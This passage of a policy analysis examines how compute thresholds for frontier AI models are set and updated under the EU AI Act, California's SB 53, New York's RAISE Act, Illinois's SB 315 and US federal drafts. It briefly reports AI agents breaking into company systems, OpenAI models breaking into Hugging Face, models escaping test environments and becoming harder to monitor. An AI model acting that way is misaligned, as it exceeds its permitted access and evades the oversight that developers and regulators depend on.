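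This is fast compared with the rulemaking described earlier. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the largest run grows by a factor of about 1.5 in three months and 2.2 in six, compared with 11 during an 18-month rulemaking. But the comparison leaves out drafting and consultation, for which Article 97 sets no time limit.

The Commission has much more power over which models are classed as posing systemic risk than over what their providers must do. Under Article 51(3), it can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Under Article 52(4), it can revise the Annex XIII criteria. But the delegated powers listed in Article 97 don't cover Article 55, which sets the extra duties for systemic-risk models, so changing those duties takes a new law. Article 51(3) doesn't address whether the Commission could replace the number with a formula, such as a tenth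 of the largest training run. A formula might count as amending the threshold, but a company that disliked the result could argue that the Commission had created a different kind of test. The EU treaties also limit what any law can delegate, as a later section discusses.

The delegation lasts five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use at least nine months before the period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends.

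Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold, but revocation doesn't affect delegated acts already in force. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and Parliament came to regret it, revoking the power would leave the new threshold in place and prevent the Commission from lowering it again. Parliament would therefore need to stop a bad change during the objection period.

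Article 97 contains no equivalent means of forcing the Commission to act. Parliament and the Council can reject a new threshold or revoke the Commission's power to set one, but neither procedure produces a new threshold.

### Who judges that a change is necessary

The word "shall" in Article 51(3) makes updating the threshold a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when that duty arises. The article sets no timetable for reviewing the threshold and doesn't require the Commission to explain a decision to leave it unchanged. The Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year, according to the European Commission FAQ, so the drafters could have required regular reviews of the compute threshold too. They relied instead on the Commission's general evaluations of the whole Act.

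A court asked to enforce the duty would also have trouble deciding whether the threshold should go up or down. The article gives two examples of developments that might justify a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper and more common, which is a reason to raise it if the class is meant for the most advanced models.

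Erben and colleagues add that a regulator's limited staff and society's growing ability to defend itself may justify a higher threshold. They resolve the conflict by deciding that the threshold should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than every model above a fixed level of ability, so they recommend 10^26. They would rather use other means to handle capable models that later fall below the threshold, and lower it only as a last resort.

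That is a sensible reading of a law that defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. Epoch AI estimates that 10^25 was a fifth of the largest known training run in December 2023 and a fiftieth of Grok 4's in 2025. But this reading depends on the Commission using its power to designate the smaller models. If the Commission raised the threshold without designating any, a company could distil a dangerous model and face fewer obligations than the Act now imposes on some obsolete models.

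### The dispute over 10^25

Governments have mainly pushed to raise the threshold. In July 2025, days before the duties for new models began to apply, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warnings about advanced AI, also supported revising the threshold and wanted to add a mechanism for rebuttal. Article 52 already has one, so they presumably wanted something clearer or stronger.

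The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives advise on the Act. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. The legislature also kept the two separate when it reopened the Act for the Digital Omnibus in 2026. The consolidated text of Article 51 on the AI Act Service Desk still sets the threshold at 10^25 and contains the same updating clause.

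The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 15 outside experts to provide technical advice on the model rules between September 2024 and June 2025. Their six studies came out in October 2025 (European Commission, 2025). They include work by Erben and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues, but none represents the Commission's official position.

Erben and colleagues compare three ways of keeping the threshold current. A relative threshold would update automatically but could make planning harder for developers. Scheduled reviews would allow proper consultation but might be too slow, and companies could time their projects around them. A permanent expert body could watch the field continuously and respond to a breakthrough, but it would need more staff and give companies less certainty. They lean towards continuous assessment, and their main recommendations combine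 it with a review twice a year.

The twice-yearly schedule fits badly with Article 97. If Parliament or the Council extended the objection period to six months, each new threshold would take effect just as the next review was due. Erben and colleagues suggest allowing for a doubling of training compute over a six-month review period. Because of the possible six-month delay, the Commission would have to allow for a year's growth instead, or about fivefold. Its choice of threshold would then be much more sensitive to forecasting errors.

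The study recommends publishing non-binding ranges for future thresholds to help companies plan. The forecasts behind such ranges can be very uncertain. The study's projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 run from 25 at the lowest to 2,007 at the highest.

Another of the six studies offers a way to rely less on compute. According to its abstract in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the method takes scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks and reduces them to a few numbers. It does this with principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The Commission could then compare a model directly with the most advanced ones, as the definition of high-impact capabilities requires. It could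 add such a measure to the Act under Article 51(3) without changing the compute threshold. Because a model can be tested this way only after training, the measure could supplement the compute threshold but not replace it.

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note, first seen by the news service MLex, gave top priority to procedures for enforcing the model rules. Work on systemic-risk criteria had lower priority, and it was unclear whether this meant postponing it beyond 2026. LexisNexis adds that where a law sets no date for such measures, the Commission decides when to adopt them.

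This order addresses the complaint that the class is too large before the concern that it misses capable small models. "Systemic-risk criteria" probably refers to the criteria for designation. If so, the Commission was reviewing the threshold while setting aside the tool that would make a higher threshold safer.

A review also doesn't commit the Commission to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

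There are reasonable arguments for waiting. The Commission had no enforcement powers until August 2026, so it had little experience of how much work each model would involve. Raising the threshold in a year when AI agents broke into real companies' systems would also have been hard to explain to the public. But because Article 51(3) requires no published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the Commission weighed these arguments and decided to wait or simply had other priorities.

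### Enforcement with the old number

The Commission has meanwhile begun to use its new powers. On 24 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office therefore had a working idea of which companies were in the class, regardless of the state of its public list.

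Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and how they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The AI Board met again on 18 November and heard an update on technological developments. Uuk's account mentions no proposal to change the threshold.

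Much of this still depends on what companies choose to reveal. OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026). Because the Act's heaviest duties rest on companies' own declarations, an open letter that Uuk describes calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the figures for training compute. The letter's supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

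## California, New York and Illinois

The European Commission has the power to change its compute threshold but hasn't used it. In the three American states with frontier AI laws, only the legislature seems to have that power. All three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. Each also asks a state agency for advice on updates. California considered two earlier texts that would have let officials change who was covered.

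### How California's updating clause shrank

Two analyses of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection record most of the change. The first, *SB 53* (2025), was for a hearing on 16 July 2025, and the revised version was for a hearing on 11 September.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had the strongest self-updating clause. Each year the state's Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations redefining which models the law covered. A new Board of Frontier Models, housed in the agency, would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect, according to the Legislature's summary of the bill.

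Critics still found the bill too rigid. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, they argued that without a way to bring in other metrics, the law could cover routine AI work while missing small, efficiently trained models with worrying abilities. The agency could revise the bill's scope, so they were presumably objecting to the metrics it could use. In his veto message, Newsom also warned about small, specialised models and wrote that "adaptability is critical".

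The July 2025 version of SB 53 gave the updating power to the Attorney General. Until 1 January 2027, the bill would have applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From then on, the Attorney General could have defined covered developers by regulation and revised the definition every year. If the Attorney General adopted no regulation, the original definition would have stayed in force.

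This power had a limit that mostly protected small companies. If the Attorney General concluded that poorly funded developers, or developers far behind the frontier, could create a substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a prompt report to the legislature with a proposal. The Attorney General could not regulate those developers until a new law allowed it. A start-up that distilled a dangerous model from a stronger one would therefore have stayed outside the law, at least until the legislature acted.

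By September the Attorney General's power was gone. The enacted text has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature instead.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Government Operations Agency, with its board's approval | Attorney General | Department of Technology |
| Instrument | Yearly regulation | Regulation, open to yearly revision | Yearly recommendations |
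| Effect | Redefines covered models | Redefines covered developers | None until the legislature passes a bill |

The September analysis lists the change among many amendments made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature amended it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Neither account makes clear who objected to the updating power in particular.

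There was a reasonable argument against giving the Attorney General the power to decide which companies the law covered. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, so the same official would have chosen which companies were covered and then sued them. The legislature could have avoided this by giving the power to a different agency. Instead, it chose an agency that usually oversees the state's own information technology projects, and did not give it that power.

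Another September amendment made the loss more important. In the July version, the compute threshold only determined which developers were covered, and the duties extended to those developers' foundation models generally, much like the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. The September version excluded every model below 10^26 operations. The July version could have covered a large company's small distilled model, but the September version did not, and no official had the power to add it.

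### Section 22757.14, clause by clause

The surviving clause is section 22757.14 of California's *Business and Professions Code*. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend "whether and how" to update three definitions so that they reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. The section also sets an aim for each definition.

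"Frontier model" is meant to apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development. Read literally, that aim suggests raising the compute threshold as training runs grow, or adopting a relative threshold. But the committee wanted updates because it expected more efficient training to reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which suggests lowering the threshold. The European Commission faces the same conflict under the AI Act. California's department may be able to resolve it by recommending criteria based on capabilities, which the committee expected it to be free to do. A small model that matched the best large ones could then count as frontier.

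"Frontier developer" should apply to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". The current definition is broader and covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. If a university consortium trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2029, when the leading companies were using a hundred times as much, the current definition would cover it. The aim of covering only developers at the frontier suggests leaving it out.

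"Large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers. Revenue is an imperfect measure of resources because a laboratory can have rich investors and no product, as in the earlier example. The department could recommend counting investment or research spending as well. The choice affects which duties a company has. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents. Only large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

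None of these aims covers a dangerous developer that is small or behind the frontier. The July draft required the Attorney General to tell the legislature about such developers. The enacted section has no equivalent duty, although the department could probably raise the subject anyway.

The department must take five factors into account:

1. similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations;
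2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
3. whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it;
4. how simple it is to work out who is covered;
5. whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The preference for early and simple answers favours compute and revenue, which California already uses, over capability tests. A capability criterion would be easier for outsiders to verify, but the department would have to explain why that outweighed speed and simplicity. Bommasani and colleagues had advised policymakers to make sure they could replace the metrics as well as adjust the thresholds. Section 22757.14 allows the department to recommend new metrics but gives it several reasons not to.

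The federal factor is stronger than the others because the department "shall align" its recommendations with any definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of California's law. The July analysis lists the same five factors for the Attorney General's regulations but mentions no duty to align, so the legislature may have added that duty along with the other late changes.

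The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by rule. If Congress passed the bill and the official raised the compute threshold to 10^27, California's department would have to recommend the same number or explain why that number conflicted with the state law's purposes. It could argue, for example, that the higher threshold left out models capable of catastrophic harm. The duty binds only the department, so the legislature could still keep 10^26 unless federal law overrode the state law.

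The remaining provisions are procedural. The department reports its recommendations to the legislature. The Attorney General does not hold the updating power but must publish a yearly summary of whistleblower complaints, with names removed.

### If the legislature ignores the advice

If the legislature ignores a recommendation, the definitions stay as they are. The section sets no deadline for a response, requires no hearing or vote, and does not make a recommendation take effect automatically after a certain time. The department reports again the following year. The section provides no penalty if the department is late or recommends no change.

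A willing legislature could still act fairly quickly. SB 53 reached its final form in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. If the department recommended a threshold of 10^27 on 1 January 2027 and a bill followed the same calendar, the new threshold would apply from 1 January 2028, six months faster than the rulemaking in the earlier example. But the bill could be hard to pass, because companies that gain from the old threshold can lobby both houses and the governor. The 2025 amendments suggest that such lobbying can work.

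California's department must report every year but can't make changes itself. This is nearly the reverse of the EU's arrangement, where the Commission can change the threshold but has no duty to review it regularly. California's reports should at least make neglect easier to see, because if legislators let the threshold become outdated, there will be a series of official documents recommending an update.

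### Two reports in November 2026

In November 2026, weeks before the department's first deadline, two reports appeared on what California should do next. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) discuss how to carry out SB 53 and similar laws. As they describe it, the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and lets government bodies verify what the companies claim. The disclosures should produce evidence for later policies. They list which companies the law should cover among the early design choices that they expect to shape California's approach "for years to come".

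This fits Collingridge's warning about entrenchment, but coverage is an unusual implementation choice because the statute defines which companies the law covers. California's agencies can decide only matters such as how to sort incident reports or what guidance to give on safety frameworks. The department's first recommendations are therefore the main opportunity to reconsider coverage before companies and officials get used to the current definitions.

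The timing makes it harder for the department to use the evidence SB 53 produces. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature summaries of critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General's whistleblower reports begin on the same date. The department may have to finish its recommendations before the first reports are final. By 2028 it will have a full year of reports to use.

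The Government Operations Agency's report of 18 November goes well beyond updating definitions. Newsom had ordered it in September, and the agency consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists three main proposals:

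- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state would have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input".

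Each proposal would change the role of triggers in California law. A standard for all AI companies wouldn't depend on 10^26 operations or $500 million, so the stale-threshold problem would matter less for that duty. But a three-person start-up might have to pay for independent testing unless the legislature exempted small companies, which would create another threshold.

The shutdown power would depend on an official's judgement that there was an emergency. The official could therefore respond to a danger nobody had foreseen, including one from a model far below the compute threshold. The power would also give the official a great deal of discretion, and a company ordered to switch off its main product would almost certainly go to court.

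A cap on self-improvement needs a workable definition. If "without human input" were the legal test, a developer might avoid it by having an engineer approve each step without understanding it. Accounts also differ on what the report recommends. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said it included a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), whereas the Governor's office describes a power to impose a cap. The legislature would decide on a ban itself, but a power would leave an official to decide when to impose a cap and how tight to make it.

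These are still recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, so the legislature could receive his proposals and the department's first advice on definitions in the same month. The governor's larger package may well crowd out the department's advice. But if the legislature is rewriting the law, it could also restore an updating power with little extra political difficulty.

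Newsom's position has changed a lot since he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. Of these requirements, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 kept only audits, starting in 2030, and a duty to disclose whether a developer could shut down its model. The Governor's office now recommends mandatory outside testing and a shutdown power for the state, citing dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments.

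### New York before and after its amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text targeted developers that spent more than $100 million on training (TechRepublic, *New York’s RAISE Act*, 2025) and combined this cost test with the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The cost test, like the one in SB 1047, would have made coverage depend on the price of computing. On Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed as in the Commission's worked example, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $112 million and meet the cost test. If the price fell below about $1.78, the same run would cost less than $100 million, and the law would not cover the model.

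Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the original article. The new article uses California's two tiers and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

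The replacement changed which companies face the heaviest duties. A laboratory that spends $150 million training a frontier model but has no revenue would have met the original act's spending test. Under the replacement, it is only a frontier developer, with lighter duties. A company with $600 million in revenue that trains a similar model for $90 million would have fallen outside the original act, but is now a large frontier developer.

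The original act appears to have given nobody the power to update its thresholds. It is less clear whether the amended act gives anyone that power. The amended act creates an office that can issue regulations, within New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a power to implement the law, which could include additional reporting or publication requirements. From January 2028 the office must also report to the governor and legislature, with any recommendations for updating the act.

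New York's office probably can't change the thresholds, because they are part of the statute and a general power to implement a law doesn't usually include a power to rewrite it. A summary by the accounting firm KPMG lists "updating definitions" among the office's tasks, which suggests that it can, but KPMG describes California's Department of Technology in nearly the same terms, and that department can only recommend changes.

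New York appears to have divided its powers in the opposite way from the EU, where the Commission has more say over which models are covered than over what their developers must do. New York's office can add to developers' reporting duties but can't change which developers have them. It could respond to a new kind of incident by asking large developers for more information, but a capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still not be covered.

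The amended act reduces the risk of "null compliance", in which outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is exempt or breaking the law. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years, or when their ownership changes. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The developer still judges first whether it has crossed the thresholds, but the office can compare its list of filers with the companies known to train large models.

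### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's definitions closely follow California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to a later stage.

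Nobody in Illinois can change the threshold by regulation. From 1 January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must send the governor and the General Assembly a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this Act, if any". The agency must consult the Attorney General, but the Act doesn't specify which definitions to review, what they should achieve or which factors to weigh. An earlier bill, the *AI Safety Measures Act* (SB 3312), was closer to California's model. It would have had the state's technology department review the definitions and recommend updates, but the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee in May 2026.

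The agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident-reporting and audit requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then comply with those instead. This lets Illinois adjust to new federal rules without a legislative vote, but it changes only how a developer meets its duties, not the thresholds.

Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers, which neither California nor New York requires. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. A company whose revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April.

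| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Who advises | Department of Technology | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| First advice due | 1 January 2027 | January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Subject of the advice | Three definitions, with aims and factors | The act in general | The act in general |
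| Who can change the threshold | Legislature | Legislature, most likely | Legislature |

### When one state moves

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have created a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. Wiley Rein calls New York's law "another unique state standard". Both descriptions are partly right, since the laws share the same thresholds but impose different duties. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

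The states copied the same numbers into their statutes but didn't link the statutes to each other. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, New York's and Illinois's would stay at 10^26 until their own legislatures acted. A company with a 3 × 10^26 model would no longer need to publish a transparency report under California law but still would under New York's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' reports and safety frameworks as identical, so the change would save the company very little work.

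If one state lowers its threshold below the others', the lower threshold effectively applies nationwide for the duties that the states share. For example, if California alone moved to 10^25, every developer offering a model above that threshold in California would have to publish a report there, which anyone in New York or Illinois could read. All three legislatures would have to agree to cut these duties back.

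When only one state imposes a duty, that state's definitions determine who must comply. Suppose California counted investment as well as revenue, and a laboratory with rich investors but no product became a large frontier developer there. The laboratory would have to publish a safety framework, which people everywhere could use. It would still not need an independent audit, because Illinois, which requires the audit, counts only revenue.

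Copying may also make the 10^26 threshold harder to change. California's department must aim for definitions that reflect "widely accepted" national standards, and a threshold that three large states share looks increasingly like one, even though New York and Illinois took it largely from California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that also includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Each state that adopts the threshold makes it look slightly more widely accepted, but this isn't evidence that the number is right.

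The harm from an outdated threshold depends on the duties attached to it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If a law mainly requires companies to publish documents that many of them already write, covering a few obsolete models does little harm. California is now considering proposals with much heavier duties. If the legislature tied independent testing or limits on self-improvement to the existing definitions, a badly placed threshold would impose large costs on developers of some harmless models and exempt some dangerous models from the state's strongest protections.

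## Threshold clauses in US federal orders and bills

In 2023 the federal government had a compute threshold that an agency could update, which no state seems to have now. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report, and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". The order's 10^26 threshold was to apply until the department produced its own definition.

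The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024. It kept the 10^26 threshold and would have required companies to report every quarter on large training runs under way or planned for the next six months. The department hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so no updated threshold took effect.

An updating power that rests on an executive order lasts only as long as the order, which a president can revoke in a day without a vote or public comment. If the department had finished its rule in time, the new administration would have had to repeal the rule separately. That might not have taken long, since the administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule within four months of taking office. A power in a statute is much harder to remove, because repeal normally requires both houses of Congress and the president's signature.

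### The June 2026 draft

The first of the 2026 proposals would not have given an agency this power. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on 4 June. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos had motivated her to join.

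The draft sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and other later training. A company is a frontier developer only if it also had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and a large frontier developer if it had more than $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the lower revenue test departs from the state laws. A well-funded laboratory that trained such a model but had no revenue would have light duties in California and none as a frontier developer under the draft.

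The updating clause resembles a shortened version of California's. From 1 January 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would send Congress yearly recommendations for updating the same three definitions. The clause omits California's aims for each definition and the state's concern that outsiders should be able to verify who is covered.

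The draft's expiry date would probably do more than the advice to keep the definitions current. The frontier provisions would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If the draft became law on 1 March 2027, Congress would receive recommendations at the start of 2028, 2029 and 2030, and would have to renew the provisions by 1 March 2030. It could correct the thresholds at the same time. But if Congress failed to pass anything, the duties would lapse along with the outdated thresholds.

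The draft would bar states, for the same three years, from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This is broader than the federal duties because it would also block state rules on developing models below 10^26 operations. States could still enforce laws of general application and rules about how people use AI after its release. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

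### A threshold that an official can only raise

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the minimum revenue for frontier developers. Its higher tiers combine revenue with spending on AI development, similar to Ball and Ramakrishnan's earlier suggestion to use research spending. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said this would spare smaller innovators from "one-size-fits-all mandates", in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

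Because the bill joins the two tests with "and", the laboratory with no product again avoids the heavier duties. If it spent $12 billion over three years and earned $40 million, it would be in the lowest tier and would have to publish reports on new models and report serious incidents. It would not need a published safety framework, a yearly audit or the continuous outside assessment that the bill requires of the largest developers.

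| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Extra test for the lowest tier | Revenue above $50 million in the previous year | None |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| Very large developer | No such tier | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
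| Who can change the thresholds | Congress, with CAISI's advice | An Under Secretary of Commerce, but only upwards; otherwise Congress |
| Procedure | Yearly recommendations from 1 January 2028 | Rulemaking, with a review at least every two years |
| State laws it would block | Those specifically on developing AI models | Those adding duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
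| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could "by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold at the level best calculated to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. The bill lists factors to consider, including inflation, training costs and advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency.

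The criteria can favor a lower threshold than the Under Secretary has the power to set. Suppose the Under Secretary finds that, because of better training methods, a model trained with only 3 × 10^25 operations can help a novice make a pathogen. The criteria suggest a threshold low enough to include that model, but the Under Secretary can't go below 10^26 and could only decline to raise the threshold and ask Congress to lower it.

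The bill also leaves unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 and later found dangerous models just below the new level, they could try to withdraw the increase. But a developer could argue that returning to 10^26 is a decrease, which the bill doesn't authorise.

The restriction does have a political advantage. Officials could not lower the threshold to cover more companies, so a start-up would know from the statute the lowest threshold it would face until Congress acted. That assurance may make industry more willing to accept an updating power. California's legislature removed such a power from SB 53 amid opposition from business groups.

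At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with its basis. This requirement, which the EU's procedure lacks, is useful because others could examine the reasons even for a decision to do nothing. But the process could be slow. If the first review took two years and the rule took another 18 months, the required 180-day wait before it took effect would mean the first new threshold arrived about four years after enactment. Since the new threshold could only be higher, the delay would mostly cost developers of ordinary models money.

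The Under Secretary would have more freedom to decide what the duties are than which developers they apply to. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would then review them every year. This arrangement resembles New York's more than the EU's.

Whoever held these powers might also have few staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism, and the bill's text supports it. The bill creates the post in a one-sentence definition and authorises no budget for the office, although it provides for registration fees. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029.

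### What else moves with the threshold

Raising the compute threshold would also narrow the federal government's emergency power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a risk of helping to kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding. The power covers only frontier models, so if the threshold were 10^27 operations, the Secretary could not use it to stop a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, even if that model presented such a risk.

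An order can reach smaller models only if they are trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers any later model trained this way, regardless of how much compute it takes. This would stop the developer from distilling a banned model into a small one and releasing that instead. An unrelated company could still do so, because an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them.

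The upward-only power matters more because the bill also limits state law. States could not impose new duties on AI developers in the three areas listed in the table. The bill defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold. If the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold to 10^27, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations might no longer have to publish a federal transparency report, and its home state could not require one instead. Only Congress could close this gap, and the restriction on the states has no expiry date.

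The word "new" may lead to litigation. One could read it as protecting existing state duties, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" laws that impose new obligations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the restriction is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois, so the sponsors evidently mean to displace them. California's proposed cap on self-improvement would probably survive, at least in part, because it limits what developers may do rather than what they must disclose, audit or report.

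### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 dispute

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a third text, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals in its June policy framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the other two texts. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that it would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development.

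David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The objection is reasonable if only compute costs are considered. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $11 million, which many companies can afford.

The framework's financial tests answer most of the objection. A start-up that spent $11 million on a training run and $50 million on research would meet neither test. A company with $600 million in AI revenue that trained the same model would meet at least one, and more companies will reach that size as the AI market grows. "Most of Silicon Valley" still looks like an exaggeration, since most technology companies neither earn that much from AI nor train models that large. But if the numbers never changed, the law would gradually cover more companies whose models were far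 from the frontier. A law with a lower threshold therefore needs a reliable way to raise it, though public debate has focused much more on the number and the government's power to block models than on who could change the number.

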